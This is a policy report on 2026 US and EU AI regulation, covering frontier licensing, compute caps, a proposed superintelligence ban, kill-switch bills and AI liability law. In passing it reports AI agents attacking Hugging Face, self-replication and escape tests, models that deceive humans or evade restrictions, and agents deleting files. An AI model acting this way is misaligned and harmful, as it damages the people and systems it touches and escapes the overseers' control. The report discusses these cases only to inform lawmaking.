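Some of these disputes look easier to settle than others because nobody has to give up a conviction to resolve them. Congress could adjust the dates when state rules lapse and federal ones begin, raise or lower the fines, and restore the whistleblower protection that was in one version of the House bill. Disagreements of this kind can still kill a bill when time is short.

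Preemption is harder. Within six months, the House sponsors moved from a broad three-year block to a narrow permanent one, and Trahan moved to a federal minimum. These shifts suggest that Trahan, at least, is bargaining more than acting on principle. But state legislators consider the right to protect their own residents a matter of principle. Many companies' main reason to support a federal law is to get a single national rule, so each concession to one group makes the bill less appealing to the other.

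The deepest disagreement is over whether the government should be able to stop a company from releasing a model. The White House order relies on consent. Hawley and Blumenthal would make testing compulsory but would not require a good result. The July FRONTIER Act would let the government intervene in an emergency, and a general power to block releases would go further. Better drafting cannot resolve the disagreement between people who think the developer should make the final decision and people who think that is too dangerous. The choice of tester partly depends on whether the government can block releases, because a government that intends to do so needs evidence it trusts.

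All bills pending in this Congress lapse when it ends on 3 January 2027. IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* reported that Democrats were already preparing digital legislation for a possible return to the majority. Axios predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own AI framework instead of Trahan's bipartisan deal. The Democrats' victory in the November midterms makes that more likely, and revisions to Trahan's bill that month bring it closer to what critics in her party wanted. But any bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate and, in practice, Trump's signature. A bill that satisfies House Democrats by leaving state laws alone will need votes from Republicans who have spent two years trying to replace those laws.

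## Licensing, limits on computing power and bans

Congress cannot agree in 2026 on whether the government should be able to stop a model's release, a power that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed three years earlier. On 16 May 2023 he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to take a licence away. He was answering John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican who planned his own bill in 2026. No licensing proposal for frontier models has reached a floor vote in either chamber since Altman's testimony.

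### What would have needed a licence

Altman suggested using computing power to decide which models would need a license, because that would be easiest, or using abilities such as helping to create new biological agents. Applicants would have had to pass set tests, for example of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers, and outside experts would have checked the results. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, also wanted an agency. The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, did not want one and argued for regulating particular uses of AI.

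Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, published a one-page framework that September. It would have required licences for developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and developers of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. An independent oversight body would have audited applicants and granted the licences. To qualify, a developer would have needed programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. These requirements mostly concern a company's procedures. The framework did not say what test result would make a company lose its licence, which is the hardest question for such a law to settle.

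Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported the framework at a hearing the following week, but the senators never turned it into a bill. Two years later they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which requires testing but sets no standard that models must pass. It also covers less than the framework did, applying only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Congress Docket, the Energy Department can change that definition only if Congress approves.

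The most developed licensing plan came from Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and three other senators in April 2024. It covered general-purpose models and models meant for fields such as bioengineering, if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer would have had to notify an oversight body before training and obtain a licence before release. The body would have considered only whether the safeguards against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats were sufficient. The senators left open whether the body should be a new agency, an existing department or a committee of several departments.

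Romney's group, joined by a fifth sponsor, introduced a bill on 19 December 2024. It would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to examine the largest models' safeguards before deployment. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended 15 days later, and Romney retired. A much milder bill, which would have written the government's voluntary testing institute into law, had cleared a Senate committee in July 2024, but neither bill got a floor vote.

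### Why support faded

Many critics thought Altman wanted a licence because OpenAI could afford one. Andrew Ng, who later opposed SB 1047, said in 2023 that large companies were using the fear of extinction to get licensing rules that would crush their competitors. Critics have continued to make this charge since the licensing proposal failed. After OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety rules in September 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* observed that well-funded laboratories already did everything OpenAI proposed, while a smaller one would need a new department to comply.

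Supporters of licensing answered that a high threshold would exempt small companies. It would exempt most start-ups, but not the few that might soon catch up with the leaders. If a licence cost $10 million, it would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run and 10% to the cost of a $100 million one. A better reply is that most of the large companies did not want the protection. Google told the Commerce Department in June 2023 that it preferred existing regulators to a new "Department of AI", and IBM and Meta also opposed licensing. The charge fits OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, better than it fits the industry. Even if licensing served those two companies' interests, it could still be a good idea.

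The worry about open-weight models was harder to answer. A licence usually comes with conditions, such as monitoring users or withdrawing a product that proves dangerous, and a developer cannot meet those conditions once other people have their own copies of the model. An agency might therefore refuse to license any capable open model. In July 2024 the Biden administration's telecommunications agency recommended monitoring open-weight models rather than restricting them.

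Romney's plan addressed this problem with tiers of licence, so that a low-risk model could be released openly while a riskier one went only to vetted customers. Meta's largest open model at the time would also not have needed a licence, because it had used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well under half the threshold. But neither point helps a developer that wants to publish a model the agency considers dangerous, and the disagreement is over whether it should be allowed to.

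The federal AI Safety Institute may have been too small to license models. It started with about $10 million, a tenth of what SB 1047 assumed a single covered model would cost to train. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the same weakness in a more recent proposal for compulsory federal testing before release. Under the proposal, federal evaluators could not block a model, and if they missed their deadline the developer could release it anyway. The requirement would therefore be effective only to the extent that the agency kept up with new releases. Under a licensing system, developers would have to wait for approval, so a short-staffed agency would delay the whole industry.

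The same analysis suggests, in partial reply, that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, the government could assess them faster and more independently than a new market of private assessors could. Licence fees could pay for the staff, but money would not fix the tests. The trial with 153 novices shows that even a careful experiment may give an agency little evidence for deciding whether to grant a licence.

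Altman had changed his mind by May 2025, when he told a Senate hearing that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. OpenAI had many more serious rivals by then than in 2023, which is a reason to doubt that he had wanted licences to keep competitors out. The political climate probably mattered more to his reversal. President Trump had taken office in January and treated AI rules mainly as an obstacle to winning a race. The companies have since moved partway back towards supporting government approval, most clearly when Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked in June 2026 for the government to have the power to block releases.

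Licensing failed before the administration changed, so the change explains only why it did not recover in 2025. Democrats held the Senate and the White House throughout 2023 and 2024, and in that time no committee voted on a frontier licensing bill. The reforms that Senate leaders recommended in May 2024 did not include a licensing agency.

### Counting computing power and capping it

Legislators have been far more willing to require reports on computing power than to limit it. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make developers tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected against theft and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was only 10^23. Owners also had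 to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach 10^26 in under 12 days.

The order did not require anyone to get permission. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The three states' frontier laws use the same number.

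In all these rules the count only decides whom a law covers, and a developer that crosses the line may go on to train something ten times larger. Under a cap it would have to stop. (Export controls on chips restrict what foreign buyers can get, not how much an American company may use.)

| What the count or limit does | Example | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decides who must report to the government | Biden's order, 2023 | In force until January 2025, then revoked |
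| Decides who has safety duties | EU, California, New York and Illinois laws | Enacted |
| Decides who needs a licence | Romney's framework, 2024 | Lapsed as a bill |
| Limits a single training run | Gladstone AI's report, 2024 | Stayed a recommendation |
| Limits total capacity by stopping construction | Sanders's data centre bill, 2026 | Referred to committee |
| Limits the share spent on self-improvement | California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act | Introduced 7 December 2026 |

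Gladstone AI, a consultancy that the State Department had hired to study the risks, recommended that Congress make it illegal to train a model above a certain amount of computing power. A new agency would have chosen the amount. One difficulty is that developers keep learning to do more with less. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations achieves after *t* months what would have taken

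10^26 × 2^(*t*/8)

operations at the start. After two years that is 8 × 10^26. To hold capability where it was, the agency would have to cut the cap to 1.25 × 10^25, and it would be taking away from companies something they had lawfully done the year before. A threshold that goes out of date merely covers the wrong companies for a while.

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, tried to limit data centres instead. His bill of 25 March 2026, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would halt construction until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, joined him in announcing it. Sanders has an unusual ally in Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, who also opposes the centres, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). An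 inspector can easily see whether a company is building a data centre, but the company could still train a larger model in its existing ones by giving one project more of the chips.

The California bill is closer to a real cap. State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta want to limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories may devote to recursive self-improvement, or using AI to design better AI. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter, and independent verifiers would check monthly safety reports. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the wider package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans.

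Quarterly adjustment keeps the limit from going out of date, as a fixed number would. It is also necessary because a limit on the share of computing power allows more self-improvement as a laboratory grows. If a company triples its computing power, a 20% limit permits three times as much of the restricted work, and the office would have to lower the limit to about 6.7% to keep the amount level. Classifying the work is a harder problem. Anyone with access to the records can count operations, but somebody must decide whether an AI agent that speeds up a piece of training software is improving AI or doing ordinary programming. Having to make that judgment removes much of the simplicity that made compute attractive to legislators.

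### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence, and they released it on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or is capable enough to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), also includes systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

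The bill would also pause the development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then submit plans to the department before developing a model and get its final approval before deploying it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This is also a form of licensing, but it is stricter than Altman's version because the department would get involved before there was a model to test. The maximum penalty would be 20 years in prison.

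The most far-reaching clause bans systems well short of superintelligence. It lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that had even one of them, including inside a company. They include the capacity to:

- automate AI research and development, or greatly accelerate it;
- give "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
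- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions;
- get around restrictions to hack into computers.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the bill would outlaw models already in use. The sponsors support that reading in their own press release, where they say today's models can hack into computers and automate research. Anthropic's judgement that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached the company's lower threshold for help with weapons also supports it. The ban on possession could also reach anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model with one of the listed traits. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems. That is probably right for narrow medical software, but it is hard to think of a leading general-purpose model that clearly has none of the listed traits.

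Reason also objects that the bill punishes systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, and that its criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent. The first objection would also apply to laws against keeping dangerous pathogens, which take effect before anyone falls ill, and enforcement should begin before a catastrophe. A stronger objection is that the bill's list of traits is too broad. Drafters could tie each trait to a measured level of ability, but the ban would then depend on the same immature evaluations as every other frontier law.

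Some people who want strong regulation have not backed the bill. Marcus, who asked the Senate for an agency in 2023, still wants one and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, possibly for years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Congress has not voted on it, and Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass while Republicans hold both chambers.

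Casar has since proposed a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (RSI). On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Casar posted "Ban RSI" the next day. He later said a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. When an interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and doesn't define it. Laboratories already use AI for much of their programming, so a workable ban would have to specify how much automation is allowed.

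### Shutdown switches and certified models

Kennedy's bill is much less demanding. It would require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems, and he planned to introduce it on 16 September, according to *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had already introduced a House counterpart, the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026).

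SB 1047 contained a similar duty, which opponents attacked as a threat to open models. Two years later, the idea was one of the few restrictive ones with Republican sponsors, perhaps because it stops nobody from building or selling anything. A shutdown mechanism is useful only if someone knows when to use it. OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the mechanism would not have helped until then. It also would not affect copies of a model on other people's computers.

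Representative Ro Khanna, the California Democrat who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, now proposes much stricter regulation. Gold reported that in early September he published a five-step plan that would require certification of new models, create a federal agency, and impose liability and criminal penalties on companies. Certification before release would amount to a licence, but the outline did not say what evidence a developer would need. By the end of the month he was planning a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. Citing CNBC, Stan (2026) describes it in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* as a ban on self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties. Unlike the Sanders bill, it has a built-in end, so it might satisfy critics such as Marcus. But Congress might never agree on the safeguards, which would make the ban permanent by default.

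None of these bills was close to a vote in the autumn. The Associated Press interviewed senators in mid-September, and those it quoted, from both parties, expected nothing to pass. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, explained, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

### Whether the bans made room for milder bills

A proposal that cannot pass, such as a ban, may still help milder bills by making them look moderate. The clearest evidence would be a legislator or company that switched from opposing a milder bill to supporting it after a ban was proposed, and cited the ban as a reason. Private drafts or lobbying records showing concessions made to avoid a ban would be nearly as strong. No such evidence is public so far.

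The available evidence is weaker. The Lexington Institute's *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal*, which supports the June House draft, describes the prospect of more calls for a moratorium as ominous. That suggests some supporters of light federal rules had a worse alternative in mind, though in June it could only have been the data centre bill or general talk of a pause. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, from the think tank Brookings, calls audits and licensing an "emerging consensus". Illinois has a law on audits, but no American legislature has enacted a frontier licence.

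The timing is another reason not to give the ban much credit. The FRONTIER Act and the Senate talks, including the idea of a federal power to block releases, were under way by July, two months before Sanders announced his bill. Trahan's stricter revisions came afterwards, in November, but they also followed the Hugging Face attack and the midterm elections, either of which could explain them. The ban may have hurt moderate bills, if Republicans who dislike all AI regulation can now present every safety rule as a step towards prison sentences for programmers. Casar's narrower bill will be a fairer test, since he thinks it might win over some Republicans.

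## Liability statutes in Congress, the states and Europe

Licences and bans would stop a dangerous model before anyone used it, while liability applies after the harm. Some liability needs no new law, because injured people can already sue a careless company under tort law, the largely judge-made rules on compensation. A liability statute is useful only where it changes those rules or settles a point they leave uncertain.

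### Four things a statute can change

Suppose a man who takes a blood thinner asks a chatbot whether he can also take ibuprofen for back pain. The chatbot says he can, and he is hospitalized with internal bleeding. His chances of compensation depend on four points that a legislature could settle.

- Whether the chatbot is a product. The maker of a defective product can owe damages even if it took every care, but American judges developed that rule for physical goods. If the chatbot is a service, or its answer is only information, the patient has to prove carelessness.
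- Who must prove the defect and its cause. Normally the patient must, but the developer holds the training and test records he would need.
- Which defences apply. The developer might argue that nobody could have foreseen the answer, that the model produced it autonomously, or that the patient ignored a warning to ask a doctor.
- Who may sue, and where. The terms of service may force the patient into private arbitration. If many people suffered small injuries, a lawsuit might be worthwhile only for a group or a state attorney general.

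### Proposals in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025, the same day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would settle all four points largely in the patient's favour. It would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue over careless design, poor warnings, a broken promise about the product or, under strict liability, a defect that makes it unreasonably dangerous.

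To prove careless design, the patient would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, such as a chatbot that checked drug names against a list of known interactions. He would not have to show this if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A court could also infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. The text requires proof of an alternative design only for the carelessness claim, so his lawyer might avoid the requirement by relying on strict liability.

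Complying with safety regulations would help a developer's defence but not guarantee its success. A product that broke a safety statute would automatically count as defective for the risks the statute addressed. If a court treated California's SB 53 as such a statute, a developer that ignored its own safety framework might have to compensate victims, which SB 53 itself does not require.

Individuals, groups, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue. Contract terms that waived rights or restricted where a victim could sue would be unenforceable, which seems to rule out compulsory arbitration. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the company that deployed the chatbot could be liable instead. States could keep stronger protections.

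The bill's weakness is its breadth. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue, and it defines an AI system as almost any software that helps to make predictions, recommendations or decisions, which would include a satellite navigation app and might include a spreadsheet. The bill covers financial and reputational injury as well as physical harm, and applies to harm that occurred before it became law. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* warns that applying the bill retroactively raises concerns about due process and fairness. The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* lists no later action.

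Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had led the successful effort to remove the 2025 ban on state AI laws, put very similar liability rules into a draft she called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 18 March, lists the same four kinds of claim. The draft adds a duty of care to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that breaching the duty for chatbots would count as an unfair or deceptive practice under federal consumer law. The draft would also repeal Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

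In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Blackburn argued that airlines, restaurants and coffee pot makers all owe their customers a duty of care, and that "Big Tech" is the one exception. That is an exaggeration, since ordinary negligence law applies to technology companies too. But Section 230 and doubt over whether software is a product make them harder to sue.

Blackburn presented the draft as the single national rulebook Trump had asked for, but it would leave general state laws in place and expressly allow stricter ones in some areas. The White House framework, published two days later, would restrict the states much more. The draft ran to nearly 300 pages and also covered copyright, political bias and electricity prices, each of which drew its own opponents. She was still calling it a discussion draft on 22 April, in *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum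 for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026).

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act on 12 June 2025 to reduce developers' liability for AI that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use to serve their clients. A developer would have been immune from lawsuits over the AI's errors if it published a model card and the model's design specifications, told professionals about known failures, and kept that information up to date. The immunity would not have covered recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

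Under the RISE Act, if the patient's doctor had relied on the chatbot, the patient could have sued the doctor but not the developer, even if the developer had been careless. Lummis reasoned that a professional who knows a tool's limits can catch its mistakes. Similarly, under American drug law, a manufacturer that properly warns doctors usually need not warn patients. But the manufacturer is still liable for a contaminated pill, whereas the RISE Act would have protected the developer of a badly made model. The bill went to a committee and has not become law. Durbin and Lummis are retiring when this Congress ends, so both their bills will need new lead sponsors.

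In the Senate talks of September 2026, "duty of care" had a different meaning. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might get the power to request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Developers would owe that duty to the government, so the bill would not help the man with internal bleeding unless it also let victims sue.

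Hawley still wanted lawsuits, and at a hearing on 30 September he called for a law to make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. This put him at odds with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat had also circulated a draft to make it easier to sue AI developers.

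### Two European directives

The European Commission proposed two liability laws on 28 September 2022. The revised Product Liability Directive became law and extended strict liability to software. The AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to win claims based on a company's fault, did not become law.

The AI Liability Directive would have left the definition of fault to national law and changed how victims prove it. If a high-risk system had caused the damage, a court could have ordered the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. If the victim proved a breach, the court would also have presumed that the breach led to the AI's output, provided that a link was reasonably likely. The company could have rebutted either presumption. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption of causation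 would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

This would have helped a job applicant rejected by hiring software more than the patient, because hiring software is high-risk under the AI Act and a general chatbot usually is not.

The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement". That was fair, since national governments had made little progress on the text, companies said the other directive and the AI Act made it redundant, and a draft opinion in Parliament's internal market committee had called it premature. But Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the proposal in Parliament, wanted to continue, and the Commission gave up before Parliament had adopted a position. On the day of the announcement, US Vice President JD Vance criticised European technology rules in a speech in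 Paris. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, denied that American pressure had played a part.

The new Product Liability Directive passed more easily because it replaced an existing law, the 1985 directive that introduced strict product liability in Europe. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) describes the 1985 directive as designed for mainly physical products. Parliament approved the new directive by 543 votes to 6 in March 2024, and governments approved it in October.

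The directive explicitly makes software, including AI, a product. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence in an understandable form. If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the court can presume either one if the claimant shows it is likely. Victims can recover for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. Only individuals can claim, and the directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so a rejected job applicant has to rely on other laws.

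The patient might also lose under the new directive. Its preamble says that information is not a product, and in 2021 the EU's top court ruled under the old law that printing dangerous health advice did not make a newspaper defective. A reader had left grated horseradish on her skin for hours, as a column recommended, but the author had meant minutes. A chatbot's developer would cite that case, and the patient's lawyer would reply that the newspaper only carried the advice, whereas the chatbot's software generated it. The patient seems to have the better argument, but no court has had the chance to apply the new directive to such a case.

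Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reviewed their progress less than four months before that deadline.

| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| New law adopted (3) | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared (12) | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
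| First steps only (7) | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress (5) | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia expected to adopt their laws in the autumn. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there normally cannot enforce the directive directly against a company, because a directive binds governments. Courts must still interpret existing national law to fit the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to claim compensation from the state.

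National laws will also differ on one defence. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge was not advanced enough to discover the defect when it released the product. This defence is unusually important for AI because developers often find abilities and faults in their models that nobody predicted. Germany keeps the defence for AI, but Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith, so a fault that was undiscoverable at release could lead to compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

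### California's narrow laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two liability measures on 13 October 2025, and both took effect on 1 January 2026. AB 316, by Assemblymember Maggy Krell, a Sacramento Democrat, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences, including that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. Plaintiffs must still prove the rest of their case.

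SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, a San Diego Democrat, covers companion chatbots, which simulate a social relationship with the user. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a protocol for conversations about suicide. They must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, but these rules don't cover bad medical advice, such as bad advice about ibuprofen.

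Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on the same subject, that day. It would have barred offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He said the bill could amount to a total ban for minors.

### Strict liability and shields in the states

Broader state bills have failed, whether they sought to increase or limit developers' liability. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase it. Rhode Island's 2025 bill would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the model, since they had never agreed to any terms of service and could not have protected themselves. Legislators did not pass the bill before the session ended.

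In Illinois, state Senator Rachel Ventura, a Joliet Democrat, proposed a bill closely resembling the AI LEAD Act. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026) covered defective design, poor warnings and broken promises. It went to a subcommittee in February and was still there in April.

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), was before the same subcommittee and would have done the reverse by protecting frontier developers from liability for critical harms. It defined these as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, resulting from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from conduct by the model that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would have qualified if it published a safety protocol, followed it, published a report on the model,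 and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

A merely careless developer could therefore have been liable if its model helped to injure 99 people, but exempt if the number was 100. The conditions were also easy to meet, because a developer with a similar protocol could qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed. A liability limit for a risky industry can be defensible, but SB 3444 would have given victims nothing in exchange for their right to sue. American nuclear operators have had a liability limit since 1957, and in return they must contribute to an insurance pool that compensates victims.

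OpenAI did support this bill and testified in its favour. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, calls it an initiative of the company. Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". In May, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. She said the company had backed the bill because it would help align state and national safety standards, and had said nothing about the liability shield.

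That explanation does not fit the bill's text. SB 3444 required developers to publish a protocol and a report only if they wanted the liability shield, so without the shield almost nothing would have been left of the bill. But OpenAI did change its position, since it also endorsed SB 315, the audit bill that became law. On 22 May, the day after the Senate passed SB 315, SB 3444 missed its deadline and went back to the Assignments Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

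### Why the narrow bills passed

Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on 3 August, lists one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or share the images. In June the House passed a child-safety package that includes rules on what chatbots must tell minors. As in California, each measure deals with a specific harm that legislators can easily describe and affects a fairly small group of defendants.

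Industry's objections are strongest against the broad bills. At the Illinois hearing, Bethany Abbate of the Software and Information Industry Association said that product rules do not suit a technology that keeps changing and responds to each user's prompts. She also said that liability for the ideas AI produces would violate the First Amendment by restricting the public's right to receive information. The constitutional argument has some force when a chatbot discusses politics, but much less when an AI agent deletes a company's files. Her objection to product rules explains why developers fear the AI LEAD Act, which counts a model's "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of its design. Supporters of strict liability would answer that developers, unlike users, can at least test for such surprises and insure against them.

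Consumer and child-safety groups backing the broad bills argue that AI should face the same product liability that already covers "everything from car brakes to aspirin", in the words of the Transparency Coalition, quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. But the groups' most persuasive evidence concerns children harmed by chatbots, and a legislator moved by it can vote for a chatbot law without making every software company liable for its products.

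Trial lawyers usually take a share of what their clients win, so they would profit from broader liability, as businesses often point out. The same arrangement lets a patient with hospital bills afford to sue a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Trial lawyers need a new statute less than consumer groups do, because they can already bring cases under ordinary law. Senator Sue Rezin, an Illinois Republican with her own chatbot liability bill, told the hearing that some families had already settled with the companies. But trial lawyers can't accept a shield from liability, and the Consumer Attorneys of California had opposed the one in the original SB 813.

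Each side can therefore block the other's broad bill and leave ordinary tort law in place, which both prefer to the other side's bill. AB 316 mostly preserved this stalemate. It removed a defence that judges might well have rejected anyway, so companies had little reason to fight it hard.

The European directive is the exception, a broad liability law that passed easily. Companies selling in Europe had been subject to strict product liability for nearly forty years, and the only dispute was over extending it to software. They also had less to fear from lawsuits there, because juries rarely decide civil cases, punitive damages are uncommon and the losing side usually pays both sides' costs. In the United States, judges made most product liability law, so they can extend it to software without a vote in any legislature, by ruling that a chatbot is a product.

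## Liability made by the courts

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the maker of a chatbot app over her son's death, partly because the judge was willing to treat the app as a product. Families and state attorneys general have since filed dozens of similar suits. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, reviewed court records up to 25 October 2026 and found no court that had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

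### What each stage of a lawsuit settles

Most of the suits rely on ordinary tort law, and the same complaint often combines claims of negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

| Stage | What happens | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The plaintiff sets out the alleged facts and the legal claims | Nothing yet |
| Motion to dismiss | The judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether the law would then give a remedy | Whether the claim may continue |
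| Discovery | Each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath | What evidence exists, though much of it may stay confidential |
| Summary judgment | The judge asks whether the evidence leaves a real factual dispute | Which claims need a trial |
| Trial | A jury or judge decides what happened | Whether the company is liable, and for how much |
| Settlement | The parties agree to end the case, at any stage | Only what they agreed, usually without an admission of fault |

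A trial judge's ruling binds the parties to that case. Other judges may find it persuasive but are free to ignore it. An appeals court's published ruling binds the courts beneath it. Tort law belongs mostly to the states, so a federal judge in Florida has to predict what Florida's Supreme Court would decide, and that court can later disagree. A settlement creates no precedent, although it may encourage other people to sue.

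### Garcia v. Character Technologies

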